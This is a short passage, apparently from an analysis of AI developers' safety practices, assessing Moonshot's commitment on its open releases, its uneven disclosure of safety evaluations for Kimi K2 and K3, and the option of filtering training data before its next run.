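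Moonshot has made the clearest commitment, because it set a standard for its own open releases and published a number that others can check. Its disclosure has been uneven. Its 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 had a section on safety evaluations, but its release post for K3 did not mention safeguards. When Moonshot next trains a model from scratch, it can filter the data before the main run at little extra cost.
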